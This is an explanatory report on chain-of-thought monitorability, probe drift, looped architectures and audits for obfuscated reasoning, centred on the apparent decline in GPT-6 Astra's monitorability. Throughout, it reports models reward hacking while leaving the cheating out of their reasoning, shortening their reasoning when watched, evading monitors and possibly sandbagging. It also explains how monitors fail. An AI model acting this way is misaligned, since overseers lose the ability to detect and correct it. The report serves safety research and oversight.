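Monitorability tests mostly show how openly a model reasons when it has little reason to hide anything. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers from three universities released CoT-Control, which measures whether a model can change the form or content of its reasoning on request. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, each of the benchmark's more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase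 letters or avoiding a keyword. CoT controllability is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range of 0.1% to 36.1%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring highest. OpenAI may not have counted that model as current, since it was about a year old by then.

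The models seem to understand the instructions. The Decoder reports that they complied 37.8–69.3% of the time when the instructions applied to their final answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

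Models also become less able to control their reasoning as it gets longer. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2% on chains of thought of 10,000 characters. If one version had written much less than the other, part of any difference in their scores would have come from length.

OpenAI describes the test as a canary, meant to give early warning if models get better at shaping or hiding their reasoning. This use is reasonable because the score is close to zero and has plenty of room to rise. The score is less useful for judging whether today's reasoning is complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three-quarters of Anthropic's hints although nobody had asked it to, so a model can omit a decision factor without deliberate control. No one has explained why controllability is low. The study did not test whether fine-tuning would raise it, and a model might control its reasoning more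 when hiding a goal of its own than when avoiding a word at a user's request.

### How much a model can do without writing

Taylor wants developers to track how much a model can work out without writing anything. Ward, Gould and Woodruff propose a way to do this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a collaboration between Redwood Research and three other AI safety groups. They measure no-CoT capability by the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning.

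They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each question they measured or estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve relating success to that time, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, k is how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is 50%. For GPT-5.5, h is about three minutes. If k were 1, the model would solve 75% of one-minute questions, 33% of six-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions. Three minutes is therefore not a limit beyond which a model has to show its work.

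Redwood Research's earlier version of the measure covered only easy maths problems and used Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long they would take humans. The new version includes some measured human times, but Ward and colleagues still used model estimates for many questions. As a check, they measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. By that standard, GPT-5.5 can do the equivalent of about 1,500 tokens of reasoning without writing any.

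The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. At that rate, a version released four months after a model with a three-minute horizon would reach about 3.8 minutes. A change this small is hard to separate from noise, so the measure is better for tracking a trend over several releases than for comparing two consecutive versions.

Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because reasoning models may do badly when forced to answer immediately, and a model could learn to encode its reasoning in innocent-looking text. However, some of the questions test memory more than reasoning. Unlike the hint experiments, which measure what a model does leave out, the horizon measures only what it could leave out.

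### Trying the old probe on the new model

OpenAI notes that its evaluations could also compare interpretability-based monitors. The same cases would work for a probe that reads the model's activations. But a single score would not show whether a new version of the model has lost the information or only encodes it differently.

Telling these apart takes two measurements. The developer first runs the old probe, unchanged, on the new version and records its recall at a fixed false positive rate. The developer then trains a new probe of the same design on the same examples, using the new version's activations, and tests it on the same held-out cases.

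| Unchanged probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall holds | Recall holds | The old probe still works |
| Recall falls | Recall holds | The encoding has drifted |
| Recall falls | Recall falls | The information is gone or harder to read, or the examples no longer produce the behaviour |

The gap between the two recalls is a sign of representational drift. In the loan model, further training changed the activation of an applicant from group G from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 4, −1), and the old probe stopped flagging it. A retrained probe could use w = (2, 2, −1) and b = −10. Its score for this applicant is 6 + 8 + 1 − 10 = 5, and its score for the same application without the group mark, (1, 2, 0), is 2 + 4 − 10 = −4. The old probe gave the same scores before the drift, so the activations still contain the information about the group mark, but the old probe can no longer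 detect it.

A real comparison also needs enough cases. Suppose an unchanged probe catches 368 of 400 bad cases in the old version and 324 of 400 in the new one, so its recall falls from 0.92 to 0.81:

drop = 0.92 − 0.81 = 0.11

standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08/400 + 0.81 × 0.19/400) ≈ 0.024

95% interval = 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.024, or about 0.06 to 0.16

A drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 cases per version, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.26, so the developer could not rule out that nothing had changed. The calculation assumes that each version is tested on different cases. If the developer runs the same 400 cases through both, and 56 are detected only in the old version and 12 only in the new one, comparing case by case narrows the interval to about 0.07 to 0.15.

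If a retrained probe reaches 0.91, most of the drop is drift and the developer can switch to the new probe. If it reaches only 0.82, the developer has lost evidence and cannot restore it by retraining. Either way, the interval does not account for the risk that the 400 cases are unlike the ones that matter in use.

### How often do probes go stale?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. Duan trained probes for four properties on two open models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and reran the unchanged probes, making 2,520 comparisons in all.

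Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of the comparisons. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43–54%, and about one in seven probes ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. The loss was more obvious at low false positive rates. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC across all updates was only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

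Most of this was drift. In the 42 comparisons where Duan retrained the probe, it typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek's R1. On the main test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

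The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. Duan also used XSTest for one of his four probes, and that probe was by far the most stable, with a large fall in 8% of comparisons, compared with 57% for the probe that detects personal information. The fact that one probe still works after an update is therefore weak evidence that the others do.

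Tsatsos also shows why a developer should measure recall, not only how far the representation has moved. In the successors, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the size of the turn did not predict the change in accuracy. Directions unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along w, so movement at right angles to w does not change it.

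### Thresholds and repairs

After a model update, a probe can still rank cases correctly but fail in use because its threshold is wrong. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a probe that stopped flagging harmful text during fine-tuning, although harmful and harmless text remained easy to tell apart. Scores for both had fallen, putting harmful text below the old threshold.

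Scores can also drift upwards. On a second test set, Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29–42% of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. On the reasoning models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38–68%, while AUROC changed by no more than about 0.04. A developer should therefore test the old probe twice, once with its old threshold, as it would run in practice, and once with the threshold reset to give the chosen false positive rate.

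Repairing a probe may not require new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a matrix that converts new activations into the old format, so that the old probe would work on them. This repaired all 111 comparisons that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar repair in all nine cases, but warns that it restores access only to what the model stores and cannot show that the model stores the right content. The method also needs activations from the old version, which is another reason for developers to keep old weights.

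### Reusing a dictionary of features

A developer can look for changes that no probe covers by running a sparse autoencoder trained on the old version of a model on the new version and checking whether it leaves more of the variance unexplained. Tsatsos cites mixed results from earlier work. An autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B did almost as well on the chat version as one trained for it, but an autoencoder trained on Google's first Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

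A rise in unexplained variance is a reason to investigate, but a steady figure is weak evidence that a model is still inspectable, because reconstruction error can be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than those for base models, yet they were far worse at detecting machine-written text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose decoders were frozen rather than trained. Freezing the decoder cut the share of variance explained from 80% to 27%, but the accuracy of classifiers using five features fell only from 87% to 78%.

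### When the next model has a different design

All these comparisons of activations work only if the new version has the same architecture as the old one. A probe trained on lists of 3,584 numbers can't be used on lists of 4,096, and even when the lists are the same length, their entries may not correspond if the developer trained the new model from scratch.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use a probe trained on one model on another model of a different size. Researchers run the same set of anchor examples through both models and describe each new input by how similar its activation is to each anchor's. With 100 anchors, every input becomes a list of 100 similarities whatever the model's size, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on the other's. If the probe does badly on the new model, the property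 it detects may have become harder to read, or the anchors may be a poor basis for comparison. The developer would still have to train a new probe on the new model's own activations to find out which.

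## What makes a model's reasoning harder to inspect?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessors on the company's standard tests of chain-of-thought monitorability. A developer who sees such a drop needs to know its cause. If the cause is a mistake in training, the developer can correct it in the next run, but there may be nothing to correct if models write less because they have become more capable.

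### Needing to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's reasoning appears in text. On hard tasks, the model can't finish without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, it doesn't need to write it out but tends to anyway.

The need comes from the design of transformers. While a model works on one token, information only moves up through the layers, so a chain of steps that each depend on the last can't be longer than the stack of layers. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token and read it in again at the bottom:

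longest possible chain of steps = layers × tokens written

If each layer did one step of a calculation, a model with 48 layers would have to write at least five tokens to complete 200 steps. Real layers don't correspond to steps this neatly, but the number of layers still limits how many consecutive steps a model can do per token. The text therefore serves as working memory, and people can usually read it because models learn to write from human text.

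Even on a hard task, a model's need to write out its reasoning guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears. An agent that sabotages an experiment might have to write out the statistics but not its motive, and some harmful actions may take very little reasoning. The tendency to write out reasoning even when it isn't needed is a weaker safeguard, because a model could lose it without becoming less capable. Nobody knows how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring so far depends on the need and how much on the tendency. Anthropic's hint experiments mostly measured the tendency, because their questions were easy.

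Greater capability reduces the need. A likely reason is that a model learns to predict text in which answers often follow without any working, and to predict such text better it has to do more of the working internally. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks how well the company's base models (models before any further training) predict text they have not seen:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave the actual next token)

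GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45%. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. He also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

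Developers also have a financial reason to want shorter chains of thought. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but takes more compute to run, which adds up over millions of requests.

### Control over what the model writes

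A model that has to write out its reasoning might still be able to shape what it writes. In OpenAI's CoT-Control study of March 2026, larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, though the effect tapered off. The Decoder reports that this control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The low scores were reassuring, but they partly reflected a lack of training on this kind of task. In April 2026 METR fine-tuned reasoning models to follow the instructions in one benchmark, ReasonIF, and then tested them on CoT-Control. Controllability rose by 5.9% on average. Some instructions in the two benchmarks are similar, but the increase was still 5.0% without the closest match. METR could not tell whether the effect would carry over to long conversations or to agents.

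Not every company's models had low control. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on CoT-Control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### When training rewards clean-looking reasoning

Training can lead a model to leave things out of its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2025 with a reasoning model that was learning to write code. The model sometimes cheated by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for writing such thoughts, it mostly stopped writing them but went on cheating.

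Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if it writes about cheating in its reasoning. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time and cheating always passes, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, cheating openly earns 0, and cheating silently earns 1. The penalty was meant to make honesty the best choice, but cheating silently still earns the most.

Google found the same pattern in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward depended partly on the model's written thoughts. According to the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) that the model did not mention in its chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words related to hacking became 61%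 less frequent in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the thoughts were not available for grading, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so grading the thoughts probably caused the change.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally put this pressure on released models. OpenAI scanned its earlier training runs with software it built to detect such mistakes, and found that some graders, the language models that score another model's work during reinforcement learning, had seen the chain of thought. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the same problem affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

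OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Seeing the chain of thought had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

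Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern. The remainder is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded runs, and the grader marked it down only in those. The share of affected runs would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

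or 15 in a million. The effect on the average grade would be too small to measure, and a monitorability score that doesn't test for such goals would stay the same. But the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research guesses that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens, in which case those few runs would contain about 150 million.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which grading the chain of thought did not change the properties it measured. All but one used more graded samples than any of the released models did. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks that rare admissions could disappear at a different rate. It estimates a roughly 3% chance that the released models learned to suppress concerning statements. Even then, their reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful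 action they were about to take, and the main loss would be evidence about their goals.

Training can put pressure on a model's chain of thought even when graders never see it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers can make its reasoning more agreeable too. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on reasoning habits that nobody has examined. Redwood Research thinks both effects could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. If developers read chains of thought to find and fix ways of cheating, the cheating that survives from one training run to the next will tend to be the kind that models don't write about.

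Other kinds of training can have similar effects. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) tried to restore monitorability in three test models that had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Rewarding a model only for correct answers may also be enough to change how it writes, because the reward doesn't depend on whether its reasoning is readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

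### Designs that compute more between words

A developer can also change the architecture so that a model does more computation before it writes each token. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed in September 2026 that Astra does this with recurrent depth. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that such a model passes information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers at least twice for the same token. A model that loops 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while using less memory.

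Looping raises the limit on hidden computation:

longest possible chain of steps = layers × loops × tokens written

A model with 100 layers that performs one step per layer must write at least ten tokens to complete a calculation of 1,000 steps. If it runs through its layers twice for each token, the minimum falls to five.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's design has not given it a radically new ability to think without writing out its reasoning. Safety researchers worry more about future models, because a developer that benefits from a little looping has an incentive to use more.

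Counting loops may also understate the hidden depth. Models store intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can use them. In some looped designs, the first pass over a new token can use results from the last pass over the previous token. A chain of computation can then grow with every token without going through the text. A limit on the number of loops would not limit such a chain, so a depth figure is reassuring only if it includes these paths.

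Redwood Research has proposed measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through natural language. The measure concerns architecture, so text from a model that learned to reason in natural language still counts as natural language even if later training has made it unreadable. A low opaque serial depth therefore means that the computation has to pass through text, but people may still be unable to follow that text.

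Other designs would do without the text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activation back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries less than 18 bits of information, while an activation made up of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 64,000 bits. The model might use only a fraction of that capacity, but an inspector would have to interpret the numbers instead of reading words.

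Vector memory would also make reasoning harder to inspect, because an agent that stored its notes as numbers could carry a plan from one day to the next without putting it into words.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra combines several of these causes. Its system card reports tests with monitors that saw the chain of thought, the actions, or both. Even when OpenAI gave Astra no reason to hide anything, its reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, largely because its reasoning was shorter. On some tests, however, monitorability stayed close to perfect or matched that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

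Astra also had much more control over its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote far less. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only actions and no written reasoning. Monitorability fell further when researchers explicitly told the model to evade the monitor.

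The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take humans about 30 minutes. Ward and colleagues found that the equivalent for GPT-5.5 was roughly three minutes, on a broader set of questions. But the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which could have inflated the estimate. It also had little time for the evaluation and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

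Understanding AI cites another independent test, in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of the tasks (odds of 0.25), Astra would solve about 68% (odds of 2.15).

Monitors that could also see Astra's actions still worked far better than those that saw only its reasoning. In one test, Astra had to solve a maths problem secretly alongside its main task. A monitor that had access to everything and was looking for unrelated maths caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This is reassuring for reasoning that the model has to write down, but an agent could still write harmless notes that help with a harmful task.

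Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because it may involve no suspicious action. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company probably could not reliably detect it.

Other results suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes the situation as a seesaw, with models perhaps getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. The two sides are difficult to separate, because the number of flags depends on both:

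flags for real problems = bad runs × monitor's recall

If the monitor catches 80 of one model's 100 bad runs but only 40 of the next model's 100, the number of correct flags halves although the new model is no safer. OpenAI's monitor also reads actions, so the share of bad runs it catches has probably not dropped that much. But the company needs to show this with planted cases before it treats fewer flags as evidence of better behaviour.

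Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Adding the reasoning does not always help, however. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to review records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules in a simulation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The written reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, or two models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI's system card does not explain the result or give the number of cases. OpenAI had temporarily required the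 institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### OpenAI's study of the whole training process

In November 2026 OpenAI published a broader study of these changes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models each affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

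| Part of development | Change that the study links to lower monitorability | Proxy it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity in the base model | No-CoT capability |
| Architecture | Some changes of design | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can teach control over the chain of thought | CoT controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can teach control over the chain of thought | CoT controllability |

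This division fits how these factors work. A better base model or a deeper design lets a model do more before it writes, so it needs less text. Reinforcement learning and model-written examples affect how the model writes. For instance, a model that imitates neatly formatted reasoning may learn how to keep its own reasoning to a given form.

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. Avoiding a particular word on request is also much easier than carrying out a plan without leaving any trace of it in the written reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

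The proxies can also overstate how easy models are to monitor, because neither would reveal unprompted omissions like those in Anthropic's hint experiments. From the two proxies together, the authors still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

### Capability alone, or design and data too?

When Astra came out, OpenAI staff attributed its lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in the architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was diminishing.

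Some of the strongest critics came from inside OpenAI. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and believe the dismissals were related to their concerns about monitorability. In a joint letter quoted by Understanding AI, they argued that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not pursue developments that reduce it further. Korbak had publicly attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability to intelligence, so the disagreement was as much about what OpenAI should do next as about what had happened.

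The timing supports the capability explanation. OpenAI's base models began to improve again shortly before the decline, and models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without a written chain of thought (no-CoT). If perplexity is the main cause, no-CoT capability should have changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then risen quickly. OpenAI could check this by running the same no-CoT test on all its old models.

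The size of the jump is harder to explain by capability alone. Ward and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 373 days. At that rate, going from three minutes to 30 would take about 3.4 years, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Astra in the same year. Contamination or the difference between the two sets of questions could account for much of the gap, and a change of design could account for some of it.

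Recurrent depth is a much weaker explanation for the rise in controllability, which began before Astra. Measured in odds, controllability rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. If OpenAI first used looping in Astra, as Understanding AI reports, looping can't have caused the first increase. Training is a better explanation, and the lifecycle study also suggests this. The training data may also now contain many descriptions of how companies monitor chains of thought, though nobody has shown that this affected controllability.

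OpenAI's own study therefore makes capability alone difficult to defend as a general explanation, but capability may still account for most of Astra's decline. To separate the causes, a developer could train two models on the same data, one with looping and one without, and compare their no-CoT capability at equal perplexity. Any remaining difference would come from looping, which the developer can choose not to use.

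### Does reinforcement learning help or hurt?

The lifecycle study seems to contradict OpenAI's earlier work. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. Three months later CoT-Control found that reinforcement learning sharply reduced controllability, an even more encouraging result. By November 2026 OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

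These results differ partly because they concern different properties. A model can become better at following instructions about its reasoning and still write openly about what it is doing when it has no such instructions. The December result was also explicitly limited to the scale of training at the time, so it may not hold for later models.

The findings on controllability conflict more directly, but the training was different. In the March experiments, an open-weight model was rewarded for getting checkable answers right but not for following instructions about its chain of thought, so it may have lost a skill it had learned earlier. A frontier model trains on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward it for following detailed instructions in its answers. That skill could spread to its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. This explanation is plausible and fits OpenAI's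 observation that Astra's controllability increased during training, but it is unproven.

Chain length explains some of the earlier fall but not the later rise. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, and longer chains of thought are harder to control. Astra writes less than its predecessors, which alone would raise its average score, but it still scored almost four times as high as Sol when OpenAI compared chains of similar length from all three models.

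The early results were therefore probably correct for the models and training that the researchers tested. It would be a mistake to generalize them to all reinforcement learning, or to assume without a new test that the next training run will have the same effect.

### When the activations change

If written reasoning becomes less informative, an inspector has to rely more on activations, which can also become harder to read. The main cause of representational drift is that training rewards a model for its outputs, and many different internal encodings produce the same outputs. If a layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix U, training could replace h with Rh and U with UR⁻¹, where R is any matrix that has an inverse. The result stays the same:

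UR⁻¹ × Rh = Uh

In version A of the loan model, the activation (3, 1, 2) and the weights (1, 0, 1) gave an approval score of 5. Suppose further training swaps the first two numbers in both the activation and the weights. The activation is now (1, 3, 2), the weights are (0, 1, 1), and the approval score is still 5. But the old probe, with w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −4, computes 2 − 3 + 4 − 4 = −1 and no longer flags the applicant. The model makes the same decision, so no test of its outputs could reveal the change.

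Training can cause such a change without aiming for it. Each update that improves the model on one task can slightly shift how it encodes something else, as long as later layers adjust. Duan's results fit this account, since fine-tuning damaged far more probes than quantisation did, and a single matrix could usually repair the damaged probes. In real models, drift is somewhat limited because every layer reads from and adds to the same running total. Changing how a concept is encoded therefore means adjusting many components together, which may help explain why the probes Tsatsos tested kept most of their accuracy.

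Penalising a model whenever a probe detects deception can speed up the process, because the model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by encoding deception differently. Baker and colleagues' model had the same two options with its written thoughts.

A model's reasoning is also harder to inspect if its concepts have no human counterpart. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and nobody can label examples of a concept that people don't have. Training can produce such concepts because it favours any representation that improves predictions or earns reward, whether or not people share it. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, provides some evidence. In a 2023 study, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program that did not appear in human games, and found that four grandmasters got better at related puzzles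 after studying its moves. This suggests people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts, though the study relied on elite players and a game with clear right answers.

There is much less evidence from language models. A sparse autoencoder often produces features that nobody can name, but these could be unfamiliar concepts, fragments of ordinary ones or faults in the autoencoder's dictionary. If an inspector removed such a feature and the model's decision changed, the inspector would know that the feature affected the decision but not what it means, and so couldn't predict when it would next matter.

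## How would an audit for obfuscated reasoning work?

Shorter reasoning, drifting activations and better control over the text can all hide a factor in a model's decisions, but none of them proves that a particular model is hiding one. Suppose a coding agent's bug fixes keep passing the tests it can see but failing in use. The developer suspects that the agent is gaming the tests, but its written reasoning reads like ordinary debugging. The agent may simply be bad at fixing these bugs, or it may be taking shortcuts for reasons that don't appear in the text.

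An audit could distinguish these by combining methods that researchers have mostly tested separately.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | A safety argument that relies on visible reasoning | A behaviour, a tool and error rates to test |
| Calibrate the tools | Model organisms with known behaviour | Recall and false positive rate of each tool |
| Edit the written reasoning | Recorded episodes and altered copies | How far the agent's output depends on the text |
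| Compare text with activations | A text monitor's verdicts and a probe's scores | Episodes where the two disagree |
| Intervene | Those episodes | Confirmed decision factors |
| Compare checkpoints | Versions from before and after training | What training changed |
| Run a held-out detector | New episodes and a detector kept out of training | An independent check |
| Report a bound | The counts and error rates | The highest rate of bad episodes that fits the results |

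### Stating what should be visible

A testable claim about an agent's reasoning would be that a monitor reading its chain of thought detects at least 90% of the episodes in which this version of the agent games its tests, and flags at most 1% of honest episodes. No test could refute the claim that the agent's reasoning is "transparent".

An audit can mislead if the developer defines the behaviour too narrowly. If the definition covers only successful cheating, an agent could pass the audit while trying to cheat all the time. For example, an agent may delete one failing test but still fail another, so its attempt to cheat doesn't succeed. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built detectors that read a coding agent's activations while it writes code. Most detectors trained to recognise only successful cheating did worse than guessing at recognising attempts, with AUROCs of 0.13 to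 0.65 on problems where the agent could edit the tests. They had learned to treat failed attempts as harmless. Training on all attempts raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 for almost every detector.

### Calibrating on known cases

The developer next needs the error rates of its tools, which it can measure only on episodes where it already knows the truth. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 episodes in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. Its instructions were to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and it cheated often. A language model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, aided by a hidden set of tests. On new problems, the best detector caught 99% of the shortcuts at a false positive rate of 1%. This detector used features of the finished files as well as the model's activations, so its accuracy can't be attributed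 to the activations alone.

These rates depend on the accuracy of the labels. A person assisted by a language model checked 305 episodes and agreed with 97% of the labels. Even so, if 1% of the episodes labeled honest actually contained shortcuts, every apparent false alarm could be a correct detection.

A detector can also learn to recognise the model organism instead of the behaviour. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor on only two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on harmless examples and the other entirely on examples of cheating. It then tests the monitor on versions whose training data contained 5% to 90% cheating, which is a reasonable check on whether the monitor generalises. Jiang and colleagues avoid this more directly by labelling individual episodes from the same agent and comparing honest and dishonest attempts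 at the same problem.

For the suspected agent, the developer would also need a model organism that games its tests without revealing this in its written reasoning. It could make one by penalising a model for mentioning its shortcuts, as OpenAI did in a 2025 experiment. Recall on this organism is probably higher than it would be on the real agent, because the developer knows what it planted and the real agent may have learned something else.

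### Does the written reasoning matter?

If an agent's patch depends on its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the patch. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four tests of this kind. The researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with rows of dots, and then had a 175-billion-weight model answer multiple-choice questions.

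The reasoning text changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not benefiting just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against a hidden code in the phrasing. Each test can rule out only one way for reasoning to mislead, so passing all four does not prove that the text is complete.

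Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned such tests into scores. For the score they call necessity, let p be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning and p₀ the probability of the same answer with no reasoning:

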